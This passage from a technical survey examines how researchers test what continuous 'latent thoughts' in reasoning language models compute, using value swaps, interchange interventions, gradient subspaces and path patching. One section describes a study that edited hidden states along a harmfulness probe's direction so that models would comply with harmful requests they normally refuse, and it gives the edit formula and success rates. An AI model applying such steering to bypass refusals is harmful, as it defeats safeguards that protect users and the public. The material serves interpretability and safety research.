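The cycle would produce both effects, but a value swap would test it more strictly. Damage at a storage step shows only that the model depends on something there, and a jump in accuracy after a computation step shows only that a better answer has become available. A swap would replace a stored operand, say a 5 with a 4, and check whether the next computation step produces the new result.

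The cycle does not appear to be a general property of latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found similar alternation when they decoded CODI on GPT-2, but not when they decoded Coconut. In one Coconut example, the intermediate results 30, 40 and 70 appeared at latent positions 1, 4 and 6, counting from zero. In CODI on Llama, only some positions held results, and they did not clearly alternate with the positions that held none.

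### Polynomial iteration

Word problems leave some doubt about which steps a model should take. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, removed this doubt with a task that defines every intermediate value:

s_1 = x_1
s_t = s_{t−1} × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the intermediate value s_2 is 16 and the answer s_3 is 33. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model with six continuous thoughts on this task.

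The first experiment doubled one input (mod 50) and copied states from the original run into the changed run, using only problems the model had originally solved. After a change to x_2, restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent reasoning recovered every original answer, provided the state was patched after the second layer. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% of answers, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring later thoughts recovered none.

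Changing x_3 gave the opposite pattern. Restoring any thought recovered nothing, while restoring the position that produces the answer, again after the second layer, recovered everything. The model apparently keeps s_2 in its latent steps, reads x_3 directly from the prompt and combines the two at the end.

The second experiment was an interchange intervention. Liang and Pan paired problems that shared x_3 but differed in s_2, then moved the state at one position from one problem to the other.

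| Position swapped | Answer changed | Answer became the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| First thought | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Second thought | 91.0% | 71.5% |

By the fifth thought, only 0.5% of answers became the donor's. The table also shows that after swaps at the second thought, 19.5% of problems got a new answer that the algorithm did not predict. A flip rate includes these changes, so it is a weaker test than checking for the predicted answer.

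The pairs have the same weakness as donors with equal multipliers in the team problem. Both problems in a pair share x_3, so the predicted answer is always the donor's own answer, and the swap alone cannot show whether s_2 or a finished answer was moved. The first experiment makes a finished answer unlikely, since it would depend on x_3 and restoring the thoughts did nothing after a change to x_3. Donors with a different x_3 would test this directly. For the base problem above, the donor 4, 6, 3 has s_2 = 25 and an answer of 26, while moving its s_2 should produce 25 × 2 + 1 = 51, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 50.

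The strong effect at the opening marker also makes it unclear where the model calculates s_2. A simple classifier could read s_2 there after the second layer, before the model had produced any continuous thoughts. On these short problems, the thoughts may mainly carry a value that the model worked out while reading the prompt.

The value s_2 also remained readable long after swaps had stopped working, with decoding giving it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across all six thoughts. Liang and Pan conclude that s_2 no longer determines the answer mainly through the later thoughts.

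Another of their experiments suggests that those thoughts contribute more than this implies. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the latent steps and both markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. When they then left one thought available at a time, accuracy was 97% with only the second thought, 80% with only the fourth and 47% with only the fifth. A swap at the fifth thought may have failed because the model could still read the original value from earlier thoughts, whereas a swap at the first can also change all the later copies.

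### When problems get longer

Liang and Pan's results also show that an algorithm can describe a model well on short problems and badly on longer ones. Problems with three updates have two intermediate values. In most training runs, s_2 was available in the early thoughts and s_3 at the closing marker, but in some runs only s_3 was readable.

With four or more updates, usually only the last intermediate value was readable, or sometimes the last two. This held even with 31 updates, and providing up to 20 thoughts did not reliably produce a longer chain. "Compute each value in turn" therefore describes the model poorly on these problems.

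Liang and Pan attribute the change to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 mod 50 maps all fifty possible states onto only five, so most of the earlier history no longer affects the result. A multiplier merges states whenever it shares a factor with 50, and a random nonzero multiplier avoids merging them with probability 20/49, or about 41%. In a long problem, only about 0.7 updates on average follow the last one that merges states, so a model can do fairly well by tracking the end of the calculation.

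A prime modulus removes this shortcut, because no nonzero multiplier merges states. On problems of up to 32 inputs, CODI's accuracy was 91% with a modulus of 48 and 44% with 50, but below 9% with the primes 41, 43 and 47. With the primes, the last intermediate value also could no longer be read from the latent steps. Liang and Pan found the same difference when they replaced the arithmetic with a fixed set of arbitrary functions, some of which merged states.

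### Where the accounts agree

According to all the accounts, CODI can keep intermediate numbers in its latent steps, and disturbing those numbers affects its answers. According to two of them, the last operation happens after the latent reasoning. In the templated problems, decoding the latent vectors never revealed the final answer, and in Liang and Pan's model the last input reached the answer position directly.

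They do not agree on which step holds what:

| Study | Model | Where the numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| Templated word problems | CODI on Llama, one billion parameters | First value in the third vector, second value in the fifth |
| *Scratchpad Thinking* | CODI on GPT-2 | Even-numbered steps |
| Liang and Pan, two updates | Three-layer CODI | Readable in all six thoughts, with the largest swap effects at the opening marker and first two thoughts |
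| Liang and Pan, three updates | Three-layer CODI | First value in the early thoughts, second value at the closing marker |

The first two rows appear to contradict each other, since three and five are odd. The researchers could have counted positions differently. A CODI model with six iterations has seven latent vectors, because the opening marker already produces one, and starting the count one position later makes every odd position even. But an alternating cycle doesn't fit Liang and Pan's model, which keeps the same value readable through all six thoughts.

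The fixed positions may also result from the choice of test problems. Every templated problem had exactly two intermediate values, so the model could always put each in the same place. GSM8K solutions vary in length, which may explain why Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw no clear cycle in CODI on Llama. The result for the third and fifth vectors may therefore hold only for problems with exactly two intermediate values.

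All three studies also used a method that teaches the model to write out its reasoning. When Liang and Pan removed the loss term that aligns latent and written reasoning, the last intermediate value stayed readable. When they also removed the training on written steps, the value was no longer readable. Latent reasoners that never learn from written solutions might follow algorithms that are harder to guess, and researchers have to guess an algorithm before they can test it.

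### The same patterns in control models

Researchers usually hypothesize an algorithm by decoding latent states and looking for a pattern. Aswal and colleagues examined two such patterns and found both in models that lack the proposed mechanism.

The first resembles a search. After each of Coconut's thoughts on a graph-hopping problem, researchers can measure how much probability the model gives to the categories reachable at that depth. Hao and colleagues found that the probability was first spread across several candidates and then concentrated on those leading to the target. They took this to suggest that the continuous thoughts explore several paths at once.

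Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-token model, which has no feedback loop. The pattern reversed in the GPT-2 model trained with the perturbed curriculum, although that model does have a feedback loop. The order of training examples therefore affected the pattern more than the feedback did.

The second is the scratchpad pattern in arithmetic. Decoded numbers matched the written intermediate results more often in the pause-token model than in CODI. Coconut, its perturbed variant and even a GPT-2 model trained only to write out its reasoning showed some alternation between steps. In CODI on Llama, the strict alternation disappeared. In every model, later thoughts matched the same-numbered written steps much less well than earlier ones did.

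These findings weaken any argument that infers a mechanism directly from a readable pattern. This includes arguments based on the decoded values in the third and fifth vectors, the decoding and attention evidence in *Scratchpad Thinking*, and the probabilities that Liang and Pan decoded for s_2.

They do not undermine the predicted changes in answers. If moving a 15 into CODI's fifth vector makes the model answer 23, the model has used that number, regardless of what other models contain. The drop in performance after *Scratchpad Thinking*'s interventions is also causal evidence, but weaker, because the researchers did not predict a specific new answer.

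The controls do affect what researchers can conclude about what causes the algorithm. If a pause-token model also passed the value swap, neither the feedback loop nor CODI's training would be necessary for the algorithm. Aswal and colleagues restored states in this model but did not test whether swaps produce the predicted answers. The inputs at the model's extra positions are the same for every problem, so researchers could run this test by patching the residual stream there.

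### Changing the prompt instead of the latent step

To test decoded reasoning another way, Dilgren and Wiegreffe first searched the top ten tokens at each latent position for a complete reference solution to GSM8K problems. Across Coconut and CODI on two base models, they found one for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems. Solutions from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, even when any one of five counted as a match.

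When the search could not take numbers from the question, it still succeeded on 65% of correctly answered problems for Coconut on GPT-2, but on only 8% to 17% for the other three models. Those three models seem to store results but not the numbers used to compute them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for solutions without a reference. They took the highest-ranked integer at each latent position as a possible result and listed calculations that could have produced it. To test a calculation, they changed one of its numbers in the prompt and checked whether the decoded result changed as expected. They made three such changes per step. In Coconut on GPT-2, a complete solution passed for 93% of correctly answered problems when at least one of the three changes had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did. Complete solutions passed much less often when the model's answer was wrong.

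Changing the prompt is an intervention with a predicted result, but it tests a different link from a latent swap. It shows that the latent vector responds to the prompt as expected, but not that the answer depends on the vector, because the changed prompt can affect the answer by other routes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they do not claim that the model uses the solutions they found.

They also repeated the three-mode comparison described earlier. On GSM8K problems, latent reasoning with CODI on Llama was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than answering directly, whereas the earlier study found it 4.88 points more accurate. A successful value swap shows that the latent steps influence the answer, but the model might have done as well without them.

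### Several algorithms can pass the same test

Even if a hypothesized algorithm correctly predicts the answer after every swap, other algorithms may predict the same answers. Aswal and colleagues make this point about interventions in general, citing 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who asked whether an explanation of a network's mechanism can be unique.

In the worked example, a model would answer 23 after the second value changes to 15 whether it takes both values from its latent steps or takes only the second and adds 3 and 5 again from the prompt. The value swaps in CODI tested predictions only for changes to the second value, so they support both algorithms equally.

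Testing both values will not distinguish every possible method. The model could calculate 16 as (3 + 5) × 2, or as 3 × 2 + 5 × 2 with the 8 stored only for the final sum. Replacing the finished 16 cannot distinguish these two methods. Replacing the 8 with 5 before the model multiplies can, because the first method would give 5 + 10 = 15 and the second would give 5 + 16 = 21. But the answer would also be 21 if the model used the first method and had already finished the product while reading the prompt. To distinguish those two cases, researchers would have to find the smaller products, 6 and 10, in the model and swap them as well.

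A partial success rate is also ambiguous. If 30% of swaps produce the predicted answer, the model may follow the algorithm on some kinds of problem and use the prompt on others. It may also combine both routes on every problem, with the latent value determining the answer only when the prompt's influence is weak. Researchers can check for the first case by reporting the success rate for each template, and for the second by recording how the probability of the predicted answer changes on each problem, including those where the model keeps its original answer.

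## Exchanging and steering latent states without a hypothesized algorithm

Researchers can also intervene on a latent step without a theory of what it computes. They exchange the states of two problems, or push a state in a chosen direction, and record whether the answer changes. This works even on general-knowledge questions, where nobody can list the right intermediate values in advance. But an answer can change for many reasons, which are hard to tell apart without a prediction.

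Three studies using such tests reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. One calls continuous thoughts placeholders, another treats them as carriers of a reasoning plan, and a third finds that their influence is a matter of degree. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating whether researchers can change an answer by altering a state with whether the model normally relies on that state.

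### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters to use five continuous thoughts, following the Coconut method. The training problems came from ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. They then took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and shuffled the thoughts so that each question received another question's thoughts. They did the same with written reasoning, which the prompt limited to five numbered steps.

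| Model | Accuracy, thoughts swapped | Answers changed | Accuracy, written reasoning swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% |

(Llama 2's 75.2% may be an error. It equals the score of the much newer Qwen model and is almost double Llama 2's own score with continuous thoughts.)

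Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts have very little influence on the answer, and that the base model probably does the reasoning without them. But the thoughts do have some influence, most of which doesn't show up in the accuracy figures. Llama 3 changed its answer to 179 questions and ended up with one more correct answer than before, and Falcon changed 231 answers.

The swap showed that a question's own thoughts did little to help the model answer it. In both Llama models, thoughts from a random other question worked just as well. Falcon is a possible exception, because it gave 34 fewer correct answers after the swap. If the swap were as likely to fix an answer as to spoil one, an imbalance that large would occur at most about 3% of the time, but one such result among four models is not strong evidence.

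Some of the changed answers may not have been caused by the swap. In latent mode the models often ignored the required answer format, so the researchers used GPT-4o to determine which option each output meant. Random sampling or this extraction step could change an answer between runs even without a swap. Repeating the original run would have measured how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report such a repeat.

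Written reasoning is a demanding standard for comparison. A model that picked one of four options at random would score 25% and change about 75% of its answers, and Llama 2 and Falcon came very close to both figures after the text swap. A written chain can state its conclusion outright, and a language model is trained to continue the text it is given. Five vectors could contribute to an answer without controlling it to that degree.

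### Pushing states along a probe's direction

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues steered the models towards a chosen behavior. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states at each layer. One set of probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers then made the smallest change to a hidden state that lowered the probe's estimate of harmfulness below a threshold, so that the model might comply with a request it would normally refuse.

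For a logistic probe, which estimates the probability as P(e) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·e + b))), the shortest such edit runs straight along the probe's weight vector w:

ẽ = e − [(logit P(e) − logit P_0) / ‖w‖] · w/‖w‖

Here e is the original state, P_0 is the target probability, and logit P means ln(P/(1 − P)). Lowering the estimate from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, means moving the state a distance of 4.4/‖w‖. The component of the state perpendicular to w stays the same.

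The harmful requests came from the AdvBench collection, and no model complied with them before the edits. A second test used opinion questions from the PersonalityEdit dataset, with probes for a cheerful tone. GPT-4o judged whether each output showed the intended behavior.

| Model | Harmful requests: thoughts edited | Harmful requests: written steps edited | Cheerful answers: thoughts edited | Cheerful answers: written steps edited |
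|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 3.0% → 3.75% | 26.0% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 57.9% | 22.0% → 17.75% | 31.25% → 46.75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 11.9% | 7.5% → 9.5% | 8.0% → 93.75% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0% | 11.9% | 7.5% → 6.25% | 22.0% → 75.25% |

Editing every generated token worked in all cases except Falcon on harmful requests, where it succeeded only 9.4% of the time.

Editing the thoughts barely mattered for tone in any model. The results for harmful requests are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The large gap between the two kinds of edit appears only in the two Llama models. In Qwen, the difference is about two percentage points on roughly 420 requests, which could be chance.

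The comparison also favors the written steps, because five steps of text contain many tokens, so researchers can edit many more states than in five thoughts. The procedure also edits a state only if the probe already classifies it as likely to be harmful. The probes appear to have been trained on ordinary instructions, while the continuous thoughts lie far from the model's word embeddings. If the probes did not detect harmfulness in the thoughts, the procedure would have left them unedited. The paper does not report how often the procedure edited a state, so a success rate of zero could mean that the edits failed or that there were hardly any.

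### Whether the thoughts are placeholders

Zhang and colleagues call the thoughts placeholders that simulate reasoning. The biggest problem with this conclusion is their choice of tasks. The models were trained to use the thoughts for ProntoQA's logic puzzles, not for history questions, harmful requests or a cheerful tone. Swapping thoughts between two ProntoQA problems would have tested whether the thoughts carry the reasoning they were trained for. The researchers also reproduced Coconut on GPT-2 with GSM8K, where its thoughts matter more, but they did not repeat their swaps there.

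Latent mode seems to have worked badly outside its training task. On the opinion questions, the perplexity of Llama 3's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, was 238 with continuous thoughts and 11 for the original model. Falcon's was 57 compared with 17. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the thoughts hold nothing of quality. But the models using continuous thoughts had also been fine-tuned on logic puzzles, unlike the original models, so the fine-tuning alone could have raised the perplexity.

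A swap also preserves whatever the thoughts have in common across questions, and the RoT model needed nothing else from its vectors. Zhang and colleagues did not run MMLU without thoughts, so it is unclear whether their models also needed this shared signal.

They also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 on MMLU questions whose correct answer was option C about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, C made up about 70% of the model's wrong answers, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original questions. They also trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and added a long passage about the correct answer to each training question. The trained model followed such passages almost every time, even when they described a wrong answer.

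This shows that a Coconut model can learn a shortcut, but not that the thoughts are responsible, because there was no comparison model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning only. On HotpotQA, errors caused by the shortcut rose from 20% after the first pass through the data, which used written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced thoughts. But the second pass also gave the model more practice with the shortcut.

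The results support only the narrower claim that the content of the thoughts did little to help with general-knowledge questions in models that learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they have not established a formal causal link between the latent states and the quality of reasoning.

### Steering one early thought

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which reported the drop@k results, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Part of its evidence comes from two small edits to z_2, the second of six latent vectors.

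The first edit rotates z_2 towards a target vector t and keeps its length:

z_2′ = ‖z_2‖ · slerp(z_2/‖z_2‖, t/‖t‖; α)

Spherical linear interpolation (slerp) turns one vector towards another by a fraction α of the angle between them. Here it turns z_2 towards the last latent vector of a similar training problem. The paper's accuracy experiments used α = 0.10, so if the two vectors started at right angles, z_2 turned by 9 degrees and moved by about 16% of its length.

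The second edit takes one step that makes the correct answer more likely:

z_2′ = z_2 − η‖z_2‖ · ∇L/(‖∇L‖ + ε)

L is the loss on the correct answer, ∇L is its gradient with respect to z_2, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With η = 0.20, the step is a fifth as long as the vector.

| Intervention | Answers changed | Average change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
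| Delete all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Rotate z_2 | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Gradient step on z_2 | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant the whole latent sequence | 2.5% | −0.05 |

A small edit to one vector changed at least twice as many answers as deleting all six. These results are compatible because the two interventions don't both measure how much the model uses its thoughts. Deletion removes information, but the model can often use the prompt instead. The small edit is a gradient step that adds information in the direction that most favors the correct answer. The researchers had to know the answer to find that direction, so the large rise in log-probability is partly built into the method.

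A small step along the gradient changes the loss by about the step's length times ‖∇L‖. A random step of the same length typically has only about 1/√d of that effect, where d is the number of coordinates. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, d is 4,096, so the gradient step has about 64 times the effect of a typical random step. The paper reports no random step for comparison, so it is hard to judge how special z_2 is.

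*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also describes early vectors as causal hubs, meaning points with an outsized effect on the answer. Testing that would require making the same edits to later vectors. The paper's closest comparison is a different edit, which shifts the last two latent vectors towards states typical of written reasoning. This edit raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points across three base models and two training methods. The gradient step on z_2 raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points. On this evidence, intervening on the early vector works no better than intervening on the last two.

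Even these gains call for some caution, because the paper lists the same accuracies for the Qwen model's test problems as for the validation problems on which the researchers chose the size of each edit. Either one of the labels is wrong or they tuned the edits on the test set. The paper is also unclear about what they used as the correct answer when applying the gradient step to a test problem. If they used the real answer, the edit leaked the solution, and a gain of less than two points would be surprisingly small.

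### Transplanting a whole latent sequence

The third kind of intervention in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* moves all the latent vectors from a donor problem into a base problem. This changed only 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%.

The paper nevertheless claims that latent sequences transfer a "reasoning plan" better than text does. This rests on a directional score, which was 48.3% for latent vectors and 30.0% for text. The preprint describes the score only as testing whether the answer "shifts toward the donor's target", without a formula or a denominator. There are several things it could mean:

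- It could be the share of all problems on which the model gave the donor's answer. That is impossible for the latent transplant, unless many pairs already shared an answer, because only 2.5% of answers changed at all.
- It could be the share of changed answers that became the donor's. Then 48.3% of 2.5%, or about 1.2% of problems, took on the donor's answer. For text the figure would be 30.0% of 95.0%, or 28.5%, so text would have transferred the answer more than twenty times as often.
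- It could be the share of problems on which the donor's answer became more likely by any amount. An edit with no relevant content would make it more likely about half the time, so 48.3% would be no better than chance.

Under the second definition, the effect is small but real, because two math problems rarely have the same answer by coincidence. None of these definitions supports the claim that latent vectors transfer more than text.

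The word "plan" is also problematic. If the thoughts held the donor's sequence of operations, the model should apply those operations to the base problem's numbers, and the result would usually match neither problem's answer. Movement towards the donor's answer would instead suggest that the thoughts carried a number. Distinguishing these possibilities requires predicting the answer before making the swap.

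At face value, the 2.5% is close to what Zhang and colleagues found. Giving the model thoughts from a different problem did even less harm than giving it none, which suggests that most of what the model needed from them was the same for every problem.

### Finding the most sensitive directions

Aswal and colleagues ask which directions within a thought can affect the answer, and include the random control that the previous study lacks. For each problem i and thought position t, they compute the gradient of the loss on the correct answer token:

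g_{i,t} = ∂L_i/∂h_{i,t}

This vector points in the direction where a small change to the thought would raise the loss fastest. The researchers stack the gradients from all problems as the rows of a matrix G_t and factor it by singular value decomposition as G_t = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of thoughts. The singular values in Σ, in descending order, show how much of the gradients' combined squared length lies along each direction. They keep the first k directions that together account for 95% of the total and call their span the gradient subspace.

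Suppose three problems have the gradients (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1). Their squared lengths add up to 33, of which 32, or 97%, lies along the first axis, so the method keeps only that axis. The first two gradients average to zero, but the decomposition still finds their axis because it squares the lengths.

With the chosen directions as the columns of a matrix B_t, the part of the thought inside the subspace is B_tB_tᵀh. The intervention multiplies that part by a factor α and leaves the rest alone:

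h ← h + (α − 1) B_tB_tᵀh

Setting α = 0 removes the part, α = 1 leaves it unchanged, and α = 100 makes it a hundred times its normal size. The control applies the same scaling to an equal number of random perpendicular directions.

The subspaces are small. Coconut needed about 12 directions on graph-hopping and 127 on arithmetic, out of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's thoughts. To check whether the correct answer had shaped the directions, Aswal and colleagues repeated the analysis with the loss on the model's own predicted token, and the overall pattern was the same.

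### Removing the sensitive directions

On graph-hopping, removing the gradient subspace did almost nothing. Coconut on GPT-2 stayed at 98.0%, and no model on either base lost more than 0.6 percentage points. On arithmetic the results varied much more:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Gradient subspace removed | Random directions removed | All thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
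| Perturbed curriculum, GPT-2 | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens, GPT-2 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, Llama | 33.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 12.1% |
| Perturbed curriculum, Llama | 51.7% | 50.9% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| CODI, Llama | 44.4% | 11.3% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Pause tokens, Llama | 26.8% | 25.6% | 26.9% | 3.9% |

The method works very well for Coconut on GPT-2. Removing about a sixth of the directions lowered the model's score nearly as much as removing every thought, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by one point. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the information in those directions.

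The perturbed-curriculum model on GPT-2 did badly with damaged thoughts, although it had improved with no thoughts. This fits the earlier suggestion that it writes out its steps when it has no thoughts. It apparently does not write them out when thoughts are present but damaged.

The table doesn't support the appendix's description of the Llama results on arithmetic as much like those for GPT-2. Coconut on Llama lost only 1.9 points with the subspace removed and 21.1 with all the thoughts removed, so most of what it needed from the thoughts was outside the subspace. CODI on Llama did worse with part of each thought removed than with no thoughts, which suggests that partial removal disrupted the model's reasoning as well as removing information.

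### Amplifying them

The next table gives GPT-2's flip rates when Aswal and colleagues amplified the subspace. The first number in each cell is for the gradient directions and the second is for the random ones.

| Task and model | α = 2 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-hopping, Coconut | 0% / 0% | 0.2% / 0% | 34.4% / 1.2% |
| Graph-hopping, pause tokens | 0.2% / 0% | 2.0% / 0.2% | 49.4% / 1.1% |
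| Graph-hopping, perturbed curriculum | 0.2% / 0% | 43.6% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Graph-hopping, CODI | 0.6% / 0.7% | 1.2% / 0.7% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| Arithmetic, Coconut | 25.6% / 20.4% | 65.7% / 79.9% | 85.7% / 85.4% |
| Arithmetic, pause tokens | 15.6% / 3.8% | 52.5% / 28.2% | 57.4% / 48.1% |
| Arithmetic, perturbed curriculum | 31.2% / 28.8% | 69.2% / 93.9% | 92.5% / 99.7% |
| Arithmetic, CODI | 24.6% / 10.7% | 37.5% / 58.2% | 40.0% / 94.4% |

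On arithmetic, strong pushes in any direction changed many answers, so the results at high amplification provide little information about the gradient directions in particular. The gradient directions mattered more at low amplification, as one would expect, since a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

On graph-hopping, removing Coconut's thoughts or the gradient subspace had little effect, but steering along the same directions at α = 100 changed a third of the model's answers. Steering along random directions changed almost none.

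The size of a push depends on more than α, because the edit multiplies the gradient part already present in the thought. In Coconut on graph-hopping, that part makes up only 2.6% of a thought's length, so at α = 100 the thought moves by 99 × 0.026, or about 2.6 times its own length. On arithmetic, the share is 36.9%, so the thought moves by about 37 times its length. Twelve random directions out of 768 would on average capture √(12/768), or 12.5%, of a vector's length. The random pushes on graph-hopping were therefore probably several times longer than the gradient pushes, which makes their failure to change answers more convincing.

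The same calculation may explain the odd result for the perturbed curriculum, where random directions did more damage than gradient directions at α = 10. The random push was about 1.3 times the length of the thought, while the gradient push was only 0.4 times its length.

In the clearest case, Coconut on Llama, removing two gradient directions at each position left graph-hopping accuracy at 99.6%. Multiplying the thoughts' components along those directions by five changed 50.0% of answers, although it moved each thought by only about 9% of its length. Amplifying random directions changed 0.3% of answers even at α = 100. No amplification changed any of the answers from CODI on Llama.

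### Steerable without being used

Aswal and colleagues conclude that Coconut does not bypass its thoughts on graph-hopping, and that the thoughts have a graded influence that is normally too weak to notice. The amplification results are compatible with this conclusion, but also with the thoughts contributing nothing in normal operation.

Consider a model that answers "yes" if a score s is positive. The prompt contributes 5 to the score, and the thought has a component u, normally equal to 1, that lowers the score in one of two ways:

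- In the weak route, s = 5 − 0.1u.
- In the idle route, s = 5 − max(0, u − 2), so the thought has no effect until u exceeds 2.

| Value of u | Score, weak route | Score, idle route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 (normal) | 4.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | −3 |
| 100 | −5.0 | −93 |

Both models keep their answer when researchers remove the component, and both change it at α = 100. Only the weak route was part of the calculation. The idle route affected the answer because the push took u past a threshold it never reaches in normal use.

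Attention is one of several mechanisms in real transformers that behave like this. Suppose the answer position gives the prompt an attention score of 5 and a thought a score of 0. After the softmax, the thought has a weight of 0.7%, so its content hardly affects the answer. If a push raises the thought's score to 10, its weight becomes 99.3%, and the answer then depends mostly on the thought.

Normalization also matters, because transformer layers rescale their input to a standard length before using it. When Coconut's gradient part grows from 2.6% of a thought's original length to 2.6 times that length, it makes up about 93% of the rescaled vector, and everything else in the thought shrinks to about 36% of its former size. A strong push can therefore activate an unused route while drowning out the information on the normal ones. Aswal and colleagues suspect an off-distribution effect in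 one Llama model, whose flip rate stayed below 1% up to α = 50 and then jumped to 52.2% at α = 100.

A gradient would miss the idle route in the example because the route's slope is exactly zero at u = 1. In softmax attention, the slope is usually tiny but not zero, and the decomposition keeps 95% of the total gradient, however small that total is. The decomposition ranks the directions in which a thought could affect the answer, but it doesn't show that any of them has a meaningful effect at normal strength.

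The pause-token model has no feedback loop and does not need its extra positions on graph-hopping, yet amplification at those positions changed 49.4% of its answers, more than in Coconut. Being able to steer a model through a position is therefore weak evidence that the position takes part in latent reasoning. The 24.1% of answers that changed after a gradient step on z_2 are weak evidence for the same reason. The failed attempts to steer thoughts towards harmful or cheerful answers show only that one kind of intervention had little effect, and the model could still have used those thoughts for something else.

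Two measurements would help separate weak routes from idle ones. The first is the change in the answer's log-probability between α = 0 and α = 1, which measures the component's contribution in normal use. In the example, the score changes by 0.1 for the weak route and by zero for the idle one. The second is the effect of replacing the component with its value from another problem, using the partial swap from the previous section with B_t in place of Q. This keeps the component within the range the model normally produces. If the swap changes the answer more than an equally large random change does, the answer depends on the component at its normal strength.

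## Tracing effects from one latent step to the next

If editing the second of six latent steps changes the answer, that step has a total effect on the answer. The effect may have passed through steps three to six, or it may have reached the answer directly. The flip rate does not show which route it took. The route matters because Li and colleagues claim that latent reasoning skips steps in a way that written reasoning does not.

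### How one step reaches another

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes the two channels through which a continuous thought affects later positions, the next position's input and the key-value cache. Step 2 therefore affects step 3 through both channels, but it directly affects steps 4, 5 and 6 and the answer only through attention to the cache.

Researchers have to decide what belongs to a step before they count the routes between steps. The natural choice is to include everything the step's position produces, both the output vector and the cached keys and values. Under this definition, a direct link from step 2 to step 5 means that position 5 attends to the keys and values cached at position 2. Li and colleagues instead count only the output vector.

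### Direct and mediated effects

The direct effect of editing a step, as in the first section's example, is the effect that remains when all later steps keep their original values. A mediated effect passes through a chosen later step, called the mediator. To measure it, researchers leave the earlier step unedited and set the mediator to the value it would have had after the edit. In causal inference, this is called the natural indirect effect.

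Take a toy model in which step 2 holds the number 4 and the rest of the calculation is:

h_3 = h_2 + 1
h_4 = 2h_2 + h_3
y = h_4 + 3h_3

Normally h_3 is 5, h_4 is 13 and the answer is 28. Does step 2 reach the answer through step 4, or around it? Four runs give a first answer:

1. In the base run, researchers save the value of every step. The answer is 28.
2. In the edited run, they set step 2 to zero and recompute everything. Step 3 becomes 1, step 4 becomes 1 and the answer becomes 4, a total effect of 24.
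3. To measure the effect through step 4, they keep steps 2 and 3 at their original values and insert the 1 that step 4 had in the edited run. The answer is 1 + 15 = 16, an effect of 12.
4. To measure the effect around step 4, they set step 2 to zero and recompute step 3, but hold step 4 at 13. The answer is 13 + 3 = 16, again an effect of 12.

Half of the effect goes through step 4 and half goes around it. The two parts sum to the total only because the toy model adds its terms. If the answer were h_3 × h_4, the total effect would be 64, the effect through step 4 would be 60 and the effect around it would be 52. Disrupting either route alone would produce most of the total effect, so the two effects overlap. Researchers should therefore report them alongside the total effect rather than as shares of it.

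### Path patching

The effect through step 4 still combines two routes, because step 2 feeds step 4 both directly and through step 3. Path patching separates them by changing what step 4 receives from one source at a time.

To measure the direct link from step 2 to step 4, researchers recompute step 4 with the edited step 2 and the original step 3, which gives 0 + 5 = 5. They then insert this value into a run where steps 2 and 3 keep their original values. The answer is 5 + 15 = 20, so this route has an effect of 8. To measure the route through step 3 to step 4, they recompute step 4 with the original step 2 and the step 3 value that results from the edit. This gives 8 + 1 = 9 and an answer of 24, so the effect is 4. The remaining effect of 12 comes from the route that runs from step 2 to step 3 and then directly to the answer.

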